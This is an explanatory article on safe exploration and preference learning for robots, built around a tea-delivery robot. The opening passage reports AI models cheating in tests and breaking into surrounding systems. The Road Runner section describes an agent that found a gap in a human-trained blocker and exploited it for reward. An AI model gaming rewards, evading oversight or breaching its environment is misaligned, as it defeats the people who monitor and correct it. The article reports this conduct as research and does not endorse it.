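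The rates do not show what caused the cheating, because the models differ in their earlier training, their reinforcement learning tasks and their safety training, and Gray Swan tests only the finished models. The setting also matters. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems during the July test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed to a model's rate would require testing the version from before that training on the same 25 scenarios in the same setting.

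## Can unwanted actions be stopped while the robot is still learning?

Suppose a curtain hangs across a doorway next to the kitchen, and the tea robot has never gone through it. In one version of the home, a corridor behind the curtain leads straight to the user's chair and cuts the trip to 6 seconds without disturbing anybody. In another, the cellar stairs are behind the curtain. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the robot's records so far would be the same in both.

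A learner with no other information must treat the curtain the same way in both worlds. It will miss the best route in the first world if it never goes through, and fall down the stairs in the second if it does. Choosing at random doesn't help. A robot that goes through the curtain with probability p misses the best route in the first world with probability 1 − p and falls in the second with probability p, and these probabilities always add up to 1. More trips along routes A and B don't help either, because they give no information about the curtain.

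The robot could push the curtain aside and look. But it would turn back at the sight of stairs only if it already knew that stairs are dangerous. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that a learner with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. Somebody even has to supply the assumption that similar actions have similar results.

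Every remedy therefore has to bring in knowledge from outside. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". Some of the remedies they review add knowledge directly, through initial information about the task, demonstrations or advice from a teacher. Others change what the agent maximises. A worst-case learner, for example, remembers the lowest return it has seen:

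Q(s, a) ← min[ Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

This learner is extremely cautious about dangers it has met. One delivery spoiled by the sleeping dog would permanently fix its estimate for route A at −6. But because the update can only lower estimates, they have to start high, and an untried action keeps its high starting value, so without outside knowledge even this learner goes through the curtain.

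### A limit on cost

In constrained learning, engineers measure harm separately from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward r and a cost c, and it has to solve this problem:

maximise E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]
subject to E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many episodes, and d is the limit. For the tea robot, the cost could be 1 for each crossing in front of the television. With d = 0.05, the robot may cross on at most 5% of trips.

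The engineers no longer have to decide how many seconds a crossing is worth, but they must choose the limit carefully because the robot will use all of it. Route A still earns 2 points more than route B, so the best policy within the limit crosses on exactly 5% of trips.

A common way to solve the problem is to let the learning algorithm adjust a penalty, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Suppose the robot already knows how long both routes take, and the penalty changes by 0.1 × (crossings − 0.05) after each trip. A crossing then raises the penalty by 0.095, and a trip behind the sofa lowers it by 0.005. The penalty starts at zero and has to exceed 2 before route B becomes the better choice, so the robot crosses on each of its first 22 trips, which takes just over two days. After that it crosses once in every 20 trips, the most the limit allows.

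The method worked as intended, but the user still sat through 22 crossings in a row. The formula restricts only the robot's final policy, so the policies it uses while learning can break the limit. The robot also has to learn which actions are unwanted by taking some of them. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* that such methods don't suit robots that keep learning in the real world.

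Researchers have responded with stricter requirements:

| Requirement | Formula | When it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's average cost stays within the limit | J(π) ≤ d | At the end of training |
| The policy's average cost stays within the limit | J(πₙ) ≤ d | In every training episode n |
| The robot's state stays within each limit | k(sₜ) ≤ 0 | At every moment t |

Here J is the average total cost of a policy, and k is a function that engineers design to be zero or negative in every safe state.

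### Keeping every movement inside a safe set

Liu and colleagues aim to meet the requirement in the last row. Their method, ATACOM, converts each command the learner produces into a safe one before it reaches the motors.

Take a robot that drives straight towards the top of a staircase. The slack, μ, is the distance it has left before the edge. ATACOM lets this distance shrink only at a rate that depends on

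α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1

which falls to zero as the robot gets closer. The constant β sets how late the braking starts. For motion along a line, the method multiplies the speed that the learner asks for by α/√(1 + α²). With β = 5 and a command of 0.5 metres per second, the robot moves at practically full speed when it is a metre from the edge, at 0.27 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, and at under 0.03 when it is 1 centimetre away. In theory, it never reaches the edge.

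The conversion works for any command, so the engineers can keep any exploration rule they like. For example, it turns a random command to rush at the stairs into a slow approach.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The engineers know every limit and can write it as a smooth function.
- They have an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands.
- Some available movement always keeps the robot within all the limits at once.

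Liu and colleagues prove that if outside disturbances to the robot stay below a fixed size, any violations also stay below a fixed size.

One test of the last assumption used a simulated robot that had to reach a target among moving obstacles. When the obstacles moved at up to half the robot's top speed and the robot knew their exact velocities, it succeeded every time. With ten obstacles circling at up to one and a half times its speed, it succeeded in 87% of episodes. This fell to 58% when the robot had to estimate their velocities from noisy positions, and to 24% when it treated them as standing still. A dog or a toddler can easily outrun a home robot, which would also have to estimate their velocities.

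The method did well on a real robot arm that played air hockey. The arm had learned in a simulator, where it scored on 87% of its shots, but on the real table it scored on only 12%. Liu and colleagues let it keep learning there for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours. Its success rate rose to 71%, against 30% for a conventional planning program, and violations of the limits stayed close to zero in tests along the way. In simulation, violations became more common when the model overestimated how fast the arm could move, because the arm then couldn't carry out its commands.

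The air-hockey experiment involved no people near the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) adapted an earlier version of the method to robots that work near people, with a learned measure of distance as the limit. According to Liu and colleagues, this let a robot hold a cup upright in a shared workspace without colliding with a person. But before the air-hockey experiment, researchers had used the method on real robots only with policies trained beforehand, so the 2022 result is weak evidence that a robot can explore safely beside a real person.

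Limits of this kind also slow learning. In the staircase example, ATACOM slows the robot near the edge even when it is backing away from the stairs. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the method so that it slows only movements towards a limit, and simulated robots then learned significantly faster. The safety guarantee stays the same, and it still requires a perfect model of the robot and its limits.

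### Starting from a cautious policy

Engineers often have no exact model, but they may have a safe but slow policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that uses such a policy as a fallback. SOOPER also learns a model of the robot's surroundings and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are for each action.

Before each real action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The forecast includes an extra amount for uncertainty. SOOPER adds this forecast to the cost the robot has already incurred in this episode. If the total is below the limit d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

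Suppose the robot's score for unwanted actions has a limit of 1 and is already 0.2. The model predicts that a shortcut would add 0.3, and the margin for uncertainty is 0.6. The total is 1.1, so the robot follows the cautious policy. After more trips nearby, the model's predictions are less uncertain and the margin has dropped to 0.3. The total is now 0.8, so the robot takes the shortcut.

The riskier exploration takes place inside the learned model, where a fall does no damage. A simulated run ends where the cautious policy would take over on the real robot, and the agent receives the return that the cautious policy could be relied on to earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid these points when it can earn more by doing so. It also receives a bonus for actions whose outcomes are uncertain under the model, which steers the real robot towards useful new data within the limit.

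Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the robot's average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that costs and movements change at no more than a known rate. The last assumption helps the robot tell the two worlds apart. If the robot has reached the curtain without harm, it can infer something about the first centimetre behind the curtain. Stairs are a difficult case, because a single centimetre can separate a safe position from a fall.

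In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task and did at least as well as any rival method that also stayed within it. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car, in five separate runs, to drive round three tyres to a goal. The car eventually earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy it started with, and it stayed within the limit throughout.

The limit still applies to an average. If a collision counts as 100 and the limit is 1, a policy with a 1% chance of a collision in each episode satisfies it. Over 100 episodes, that policy has a 63% chance of at least one collision. If the limit were zero, the robot would follow the cautious policy forever and learn nothing new, because no forecast can be below zero. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems. A race car goes back to the start after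 each run, but resetting a robot in a home requires somebody to pick it up.

### A person who blocks disasters

Both methods need someone to define the danger in advance. Saunders and colleagues instead let a human overseer judge each action as it came up. They counted an action as catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even at the start of training.

They tried this on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each. The catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. All three catastrophes can be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

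For about four hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the *blocker*, then learned to imitate these decisions. Saunders and colleagues set it to block in doubtful cases too, since a missed catastrophe was worse than an unnecessary block. The blocker then took over from the researcher, the game returned to normal speed, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours.

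The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were free to cause them. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the *Pong* agent attempted a catastrophe while the blocker was protecting it. It made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes. The number rose to 79 when they made the agent always choose its top-rated action, and fell to 3 when they stopped it from learning but let it keep making random choices. It reached zero only when they stopped the learning and also removed the random choices.

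Exploration was therefore not the main cause. A neural network that hasn't encountered a bad outcome for a long time can forget what it learned about that outcome, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A robot that learns with a neural network may need its safeguards for as long as it keeps learning.

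*Road Runner* was harder because dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. An early version of the blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames, until the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the blocker failed to detect the danger. Dying there earned extra points, so the agent learned to do it repeatedly, and the death rate rose almost to the level without any oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training examples and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

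The agent had found a gap in the blocker through random exploration, and it learned to keep using the gap because doing so was rewarded. The 16 million frames without incident before that were poor evidence that the blocker was reliable.

### How long a person would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic example, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours.

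The time was this short only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A person has to watch a safer robot for longer to see enough mistakes to train a blocker. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where many ledges are in rooms that agents reach only late in training, Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting enough examples would take at least a year.

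They suggested several ways to reduce the labour. A program could call the overseer only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation, or the agent could learn a model of its surroundings and use it to predict catastrophes without causing them. Wendl and colleagues' method now uses such a model, and nobody has to watch every action. But somebody has to write the method's cost function and supply a safe policy, whereas the overseer of an Atari game only had to recognise trouble.

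Training in a simulator first has also become common, as with the air-hockey arm. This moves most mistakes out of the real world, but it doesn't make a blocker easier to train on the real robot, because a well-trained robot makes few mistakes for the blocker to learn from.

### Rewards or a veto?

Ordinary users can't watch a robot for 110 days, but they may be willing to teach it for a few minutes. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) compared two ways for people to teach a robot. They asked 40 people, most of whom knew little about robots or machine learning, to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put a bowl on the table, add two ingredients, mix them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Many actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ruined the attempt.

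With the first method, people rewarded or punished the robot after each action. They could also click on an object in front of the robot to suggest using it. With the second method, the robot looked at the object or place it planned to use next and waited two seconds. The teacher could choose a different action in that time, and if they did nothing, the robot went ahead. The robot received a reward of 0.5 for an action the teacher chose and 0.25 for one the teacher did not change.

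Everyone taught three sessions with each method, and half of them started with the veto. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *SPARC*, give the median results for the first session, with 20 people using each method:

| | Rewards | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the robot completed afterwards, out of six | 0 | 6 |
| Failures during teaching | 9 | 3 |
| Teaching time in minutes | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| Inputs from the teacher | 248 | 141 |

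Participants also found the veto less work. On a standard workload questionnaire, those who started with rewards rated them 12.9 on average, while those who started with the veto rated it 8.95. By their last session with the veto, more than half of the participants taught the whole task without a failure. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred the robot with the veto, and half of all participants explained their choice in terms of control. Ten found the robot that learned from rewards more natural.

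One of the researchers also taught the robot five times by each method, following the best possible strategy. With rewards, the robot still failed 3.2 times on average, because even an expert can punish it only after the spoon is in the oven. With the veto, it never failed, and teaching took 36 seconds instead of four and a half minutes.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to teaching by reward. The veto method let people command any action, while the clicks in the other method covered only some, so part of the veto method's advantage may come from showing the robot what to do. Senft and colleagues also had to rebuild the reward-based system without its original code, and they used a simplified learning rule that did not pass value back from later steps to earlier ones. Only about one person in eight succeeded with rewards in their experiment, whereas only one in 13 failed in the original,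 whose participants knew more about machine learning. None of this affects the expert's result, since rewards that come after an action can't prevent it.

A veto would address both of the tea robot's failures. The robot would turn towards the gap in front of the television and wait. If the user sent it round the sofa, it would not cross the gap that evening, and route B would gain value in its table. The robot would then learn from the user's choices as well as from the time taken.

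This approach can fail because the robot treats silence as approval. If the user is on the phone when the robot proposes route A, it crosses in front of the screen and receives a reward of 0.25. Senft and colleagues warn that an unwanted action the teacher fails to stop is reinforced, and the teacher has to correct it later.

### The veto in a classroom

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested the veto in two primary schools, where, unlike in a simulated kitchen, events don't pause for the robot's teacher. Children aged 8 to 10 played a game about food chains on a large touchscreen, in which they had to keep ten animals alive by feeding them. A small humanoid robot had 655 possible actions, including encouraging the children, reminding them of the rules and moving an animal towards its food.

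The study involved 75 children in three groups of 25. In one group, an adult supervised the robot from a tablet, and the robot learned from her choices. In another, the robot acted without supervision, using what it had learned. In the third, it gave instructions at the start and did nothing during the game.

After little more than three hours of teaching, the unsupervised robot timed its actions much as the supervisor had, although it used some of them more often and others less. Children found more correct pairings of animal and food during the game with either active robot than with the passive one, but all three groups improved by about the same amount in the knowledge tests.

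Senft and colleagues expected the supervisor to intervene less as the robot improved. She reported that the job became easier, but the numbers of suggestions she accepted and rejected, and of actions she started herself, stayed roughly level over the 25 children. During the third session, she wrote in her diary that she was cancelling everything to block inappropriate suggestions. Near the end, she still tended to reject suggestions that she considered valid.

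Senft and colleagues think the main reason was that the robot made suggestions too often for her to judge each one properly. In the first minute of one recorded round, it made eight suggestions. She accepted two, replaced two with other actions and cancelled four. She also had to watch the child and the game at the same time. Only one person supervised the robot, so others might have managed better or worse.

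Vetoing everything is safe, but it prevents the robot from learning which of its ideas were good. The supervisor now faces the same curtain problem the robot did. If she blocks every suggestion she has no time to judge, she will block some that would have helped.

### What limits and vetoes miss

A limit protects only against what somebody thought to specify. A tea robot with a perfect limit at the staircase will still block the television. Engineers can add a limit for that, but only if they think of it and the robot can detect whether anyone is watching. Raffin and colleagues' force limits did not protect the tendons of their humanoid neck from rapidly alternating commands. A limit can also fail because somebody set it up wrongly, as happened with the internet connection in Anthropic's tests.

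Limits can be too strict as well. If engineers forbid the robot from coming within a metre of any person, it will never bump into the user, but it also can't hand over the tea.

A veto can cover dangers that nobody listed, if someone notices them in time. The overseer of *Pong* needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and in that time the robot neck would have made 24 adjustments. At that speed, people can veto a choice of route or the next step in a recipe, but not individual motor commands. Some mistakes also become obvious only when it is too late to correct them. If a robot enters a narrow passage with a full tray, spilling the tea may become unavoidable several seconds before anything looks wrong.

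Another problem is that users pay less attention as the robot improves. Suppose the tea robot proposes a bad route on only 1% of trips, and a user who has come to rely on it catches half of these proposals. At ten trips a day, about one unwanted crossing gets through every 20 days, and the robot records each one as approved.

The person who can veto a robot's action may not be the person it affects. In the classroom, the supervisor decided what the robot did, and the children's wishes counted only as far as she noticed and shared them. At home, the user may approve a route that annoys their partner.

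Fixed limits work best for fast, physical dangers that engineers can describe in advance, such as stairs, extreme joint angles and high speed near a person, while a veto works best for slower choices that depend on personal taste, such as which way to carry the tea. A robot could use both, applying the limits to every motor command and letting the user decide only on the route. Engineers can also derive limits from people's preferences instead of writing them by hand, but the robot then needs enough information about those preferences before it makes its first risky move.

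## How can a robot learn what people prefer before it acts?

The tea robot's reward leaves out whether its user would rather wait two more seconds or have their view of the screen blocked. The user may not know how many points the robot should lose for crossing in front of the screen, but they can easily say which of two deliveries they liked better.

Preference-based reinforcement learning turns such choices into a reward:

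1. The system shows a person two short pieces of behaviour.
2. The person says which one is better, or that they are equally good.
3. A reward model, which is a learned function that scores each step of a behaviour, adjusts its scores to fit all the answers so far.
4. The agent trains on these scores as it would on any other reward.
5. The system picks new pairs from the agent's latest behaviour and asks again.

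### From choices to numbers

Step 3 needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two behaviours, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that the user chooses either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 73%. If the tea robot's route B scores 8 and route A scores 5, the predicted chance that the user chooses B is about 95%.

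Training looks for the scores that make the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ [ μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the person chose the first behaviour, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie. Suppose the reward model starts with the task reward's values, 10 for A and 8 for B. It then gives B a 12% chance of being chosen, so if the person picks B, the loss is 2.13. With 5 for A and 8 for B, the loss would be 0.05. Training reduces the loss, so it raises B's score relative to A's.

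The size of the gap depends on how consistently the person chooses. If they pick B 95 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(95/5), or about 2.9 points. If they pick B every time, a bigger gap always fits slightly better, so engineers have to keep the scores from growing without limit. Only the gap affects the predictions, so scores of 108 and 105 give the same predictions as 8 and 5.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that this procedure could train deep neural networks on difficult tasks with a manageable amount of human time. People compared video clips one to two seconds long and usually took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted chance that someone prefers a clip scoring 8 to one scoring 5 from 95% to 91%.

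With 700 comparisons, simulated walking robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In *Qbert*, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

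People have to continue comparing clips during training because the agent keeps reaching situations that the early clips did not show. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played the same rally over and over.

### Why the first bad action still happens

In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. This limited the time they had to spend, but the agent did everything else without anyone judging it. Even the clips people judged showed actions the agent had already taken, and the first clips came from an untrained policy that moved at random.

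The tea robot has to drive both routes A and B before it can ask about them in this way. By the time its user says they prefer B, the user has already missed part of the match. Leike and Reddy (2019) point out in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that having to act first makes earlier methods of learning from feedback unsuitable for tasks that require safe exploration.

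The tea robot's engineers could avoid the problem by drawing both routes on a phone screen and asking the user to choose. This works because there are only two routes and the engineers know both. A robot arm can move in countless ways, so a person or a program has to find the few movements worth asking about.

### Questions about behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that generates these questions automatically. It was developed at DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley.

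ReQueST starts with recordings of the robot moving around. From these it learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a model of the states in which tasks begin. Together they can simulate behaviour that the robot has never carried out. The system then searches for four kinds of simulated behaviour:

- **The most uncertain.** Several reward models learn from the same answers, and the search looks for behaviour on which they disagree most.
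- **The highest-scoring.** This exposes loopholes. If the reward model gives its top score to switching off the television and then crossing in front of it, the user can reject the plan before the robot tries it.
- **The lowest-scoring.** A well-behaved agent rarely produces examples of danger, so the search supplies them.
- **The most unfamiliar.** This helps early on, when the reward models know too little for their scores or disagreements to mean much.

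For each kind, the system looks for the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ ln p(τ)

where J measures how well the behaviour fits the kind in question, and p is its probability according to the learned models. The weight λ sets how realistic the behaviour has to be. At λ = 0 the search may produce something physically impossible, such as a robot that jumps from the kitchen to the cellar in one step.

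The user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns to predict the label. It scores a step by averaging three fixed rewards, one for each label, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Suppose the rewards are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step that is 95% likely to be good and 5% likely to be unsafe then scores 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the robot starts to act. It uses the dynamics model to look for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted score, carries out the first action, and then plans again from its new position. With this method, called model-predictive control, the robot tries out actions in simulation instead of learning by trial and error.

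### How well the simulated questions worked

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that always gave the correct label. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat square without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, far from the trap. In the final test it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only for behaviour the agent had carried out. They did not learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

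The researchers designed this test so that the comparison methods would hardly ever meet the trap during training. The test therefore shows that ReQueST can work, but not how large its advantage usually is. Avoiding the trap was easier than finishing the task. In a chart that Leike and Reddy published, ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of runs.

A car-racing game was a harder test because the system had to work from images. ReQueST again beat the comparison methods, even though the training and test conditions were the same. The best value of λ differed between the tasks. On the square, the agent could learn about the trap only from positions it couldn't have reached in training, so λ had to be low. In the racing game, unrealistic images are hard for a person to judge, and the system did best when every image followed from the one before according to the dynamics model.

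This difference matters for the curtain next to the tea robot's kitchen. The robot can't tell from its records whether the curtain hides a corridor or the cellar stairs, but the user knows. If the system marks a spot behind the curtain on a floor plan and asks about it, the user can label it unsafe, so the robot doesn't have to go there to find out. With λ set high, the system might never ask, because the recordings contain no evidence that the robot can pass through the curtain. If the system works from camera images, it also can't draw stairs it has never seen.

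ReQueST's other weakness is its need for recordings. Reddy and colleagues made them by letting the agent move at random, and they acknowledge that it may enter unsafe states. They argue that the recordings need to be made only once, since the same dynamics model can serve many tasks. If a robot falls three times during the recordings and then learns 30 tasks, it averages one fall for every ten tasks. Engineers could also use safe demonstrations or records of past accidents. A manufacturer could make many of the recordings in a laboratory, but it would still lack recordings of each customer's home.

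### Letting a person drive the simulator

ReQueST's search is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), it took more than three minutes of computing to generate a single 50-step behaviour for the racing game. The best version of ReQueST in the paper's tests used 75 of these behaviours, so the person answering the questions had to wait about four hours.

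Their own method, DROPJ (July 2026), lets a person create the behaviour instead. It first learns a *world model*, a simulator that predicts what the camera will see after each action. The person then drives the simulated car with the arrow keys, sometimes staying on the road and sometimes deliberately leaving it. Five minutes of driving produced enough clips, and they were more varied than ReQueST's.

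The system then shows the person pairs of clips. For each pair, it asks whether each clip is safe, and only if both are safe does it ask which is better. The safety answer is the *justification* in the paper's title. It changes the label μ that the reward model has to fit:

| Answer | Label μ | Best-fitting gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | As large as training allows |
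| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

The gaps follow from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a 75% chance of being chosen corresponds to a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. A preference for a faster lap can therefore produce only a modest lead, while a preference for staying off the grass can produce a much larger one. For the tea robot, the user's dislike of a slow route would count for less than their dislike of a fall. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem, but their proof only shows that safety answers change the scores more while the model is uncertain. It doesn't guarantee that the finished robot will always prioritize safety.

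One person gave 500 answers in about 66 minutes. The learner took no actions in the original game during training, so it had no accidents there. An ordinary reinforcement learner that trained in the game spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. But DROPJ needed 600 recorded drives to build its world model, and the researchers had deliberately included some unsafe driving in them. They suggest that engineers recording a real robot could stage failures that do less damage, for example by letting it drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

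Cars trained on plain preferences drove onto the grass significantly more often than cars trained with justifications, which slowed down for bends but earned a lower return. When a second person answered the questions, the resulting car never touched the grass in ten test drives. It earned 2,086 points on average, while the ordinary learner earned about 2,800.

The method also depends on careful answers about safety. The researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, and the car still drove well. When they changed answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still worked with up to about 10% of those answers wrong, but failed beyond 15%. The two people who answered the questions disagreed on only about 2% of such pairs, excluding any that either person skipped.

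When there are several kinds of danger, the labels can interact. In a version of the game with potholes and other cars, slightly lowering the weight on avoiding other cars led to more collisions, as expected. The car also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

### Asking without any recordings

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposes EARS, a method that needs no recordings. EARS describes each behaviour by a few totals instead of simulating it step by step.

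Two language models first discuss the task, one playing the person with a stake in the result and the other a facilitator. They agree on a short list of measurable things that might matter, write a small program to measure each one, and guess the likely range of each measurement. For the tea robot, the list might contain how many seconds a delivery takes and how many times the robot crosses in front of the screen. EARS then makes up deliveries by drawing random totals from these ranges, and asks about the pairs whose answers it is least sure of. The two deliveries in a pair differ in at most two totals, to make them easier to compare.

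Three questions would already tell the engineers a lot about the tea robot's user, for whom a crossing is as bad as five seconds of waiting:

- **12 seconds without a crossing, or 10 seconds with one?** The user picks the delivery without a crossing, so a crossing is worse than two extra seconds.
- **16 seconds without a crossing, or 10 seconds with one?** The user picks the crossing, so it is better than six extra seconds.
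- **14 seconds without a crossing, or 10 seconds with one?** The user picks the delivery without a crossing, so it is worse than four extra seconds.

If the answers are consistent, the robot learns before it moves that the right penalty is between four and six points. That range is accurate enough for most detours, including the one for the laundry basket behind the sofa.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations in which Pan and colleagues had studied faulty rewards. They measured how similarly the learned reward and the intended one ranked 500 real runs, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, they also had a language model write a reward directly from a description of the goals. For an insulin reward that put health first, the directly written reward scored 0.27, while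 EARS scored 0.85 when the language model answered its questions using the same description. But for a traffic reward that balanced speed against safe distances, the directly written reward again scored 0.27 and EARS scored about zero.

The answers in these tests came from a language model or from a formula based on the intended reward, not from people. Many of the made-up behaviours may also be physically impossible, and the researchers leave open whether people can judge them sensibly. The tea robot's user can easily compare 12 seconds with 10, but a doctor might struggle to compare two courses of treatment that no patient could have.

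EARS also produces only a reward. A tea robot that learned from that reward using ε-greedy exploration would still sometimes cross in front of the screen. ReQueST and DROPJ avoid this because their agents plan with a learned model instead of trying actions at random.

### Learning from people's own exploration

All these methods rely on asking people questions, which takes time and can become tedious. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) instead uses the choices people make when they look through a robot's options for themselves.

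In one study, 25 people chose signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. The robot needed, for example, one signal to show that it was searching and another to show that it had found something. Participants could browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, see a short preview of each, and try any of them on the robot. They tried about 73 each, at an average of nine seconds per choice. When they used a different screen to pick the best of three options, each answer took 27 seconds.

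A choice to try something doesn't mean that the person likes it, but it suggests that they noticed something relevant. The researchers trained a neural network to describe each behaviour by a list of numbers, so that behaviours a person treated alike would have similar lists. For two behaviours x and y that the person had both tried, or both ignored, and a third behaviour z from the other group, the loss was

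max[ d(x, y) − d(x, z) + α, 0 ]

Here d is the distance between two lists, and α is a margin. The loss falls to zero once z is at least α further from x than y is. If someone tries two barking sounds and ignores a chime, training moves the barks closer together and the chime further away.

The lists then helped the system learn new people's preferences. Another 42 participants ranked signals, and the researchers checked how quickly a simple reward model learned what each person liked. Lists based on exploratory choices worked best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Their advantage was smaller in another test, where an untrained network's lists predicted people's rankings of head movements just as well.

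In this approach, the user explores, and the robot tries only behaviours that the user has just picked. This was safe because every option was harmless and already performed its task. Dennler and colleagues assume this, so their method can help a user choose among acceptable behaviours but can't identify dangerous ones. They also expect it to work less well with people who already know the robot and have no reason to explore.

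### Learning from a push

A person standing next to a robot arm can also show it what they want by pushing it. Many robots give way to a push and then return to their original path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong.

Suppose an arm is carrying a mug high above a table, and its owner pushes it down because the mug would break if it fell. The system works out what the rest of the path would look like if it bent smoothly in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights θ in the robot's objective:

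θ ← θ + α [ Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path) ]

Φ adds up each relevant feature, such as height above the table, along a path, and α sets the size of the correction. If the height total is 40 on the planned path and 25 on the path after the person's push, and α is 0.02, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot now gives lower paths a better score, so it replans the rest of the movement and keeps the mug low after the person lets go.

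Ten people tried this with a real robot arm. Their tasks were to make it keep a cup upright, carry a cup closer to the table and keep a cup away from a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm than with one that simply gave way when pushed, and the learning arm followed the desired path more closely. Participants rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other arm. The researchers had told them what the arm should do, so the study tested whether people could teach it an assigned goal, not whether it could learn their own preferences.

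A robot can also learn the wrong preference from a push. Someone who presses the arm down may accidentally tilt the cup, and the robot may then learn that they like tilted cups. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tried a version that updates only the feature the push changed most. In a study with 12 people, this version made fewer updates in the wrong direction. It learned better when both the height and the angle of the cup needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it did better on the angle but worse on the height.

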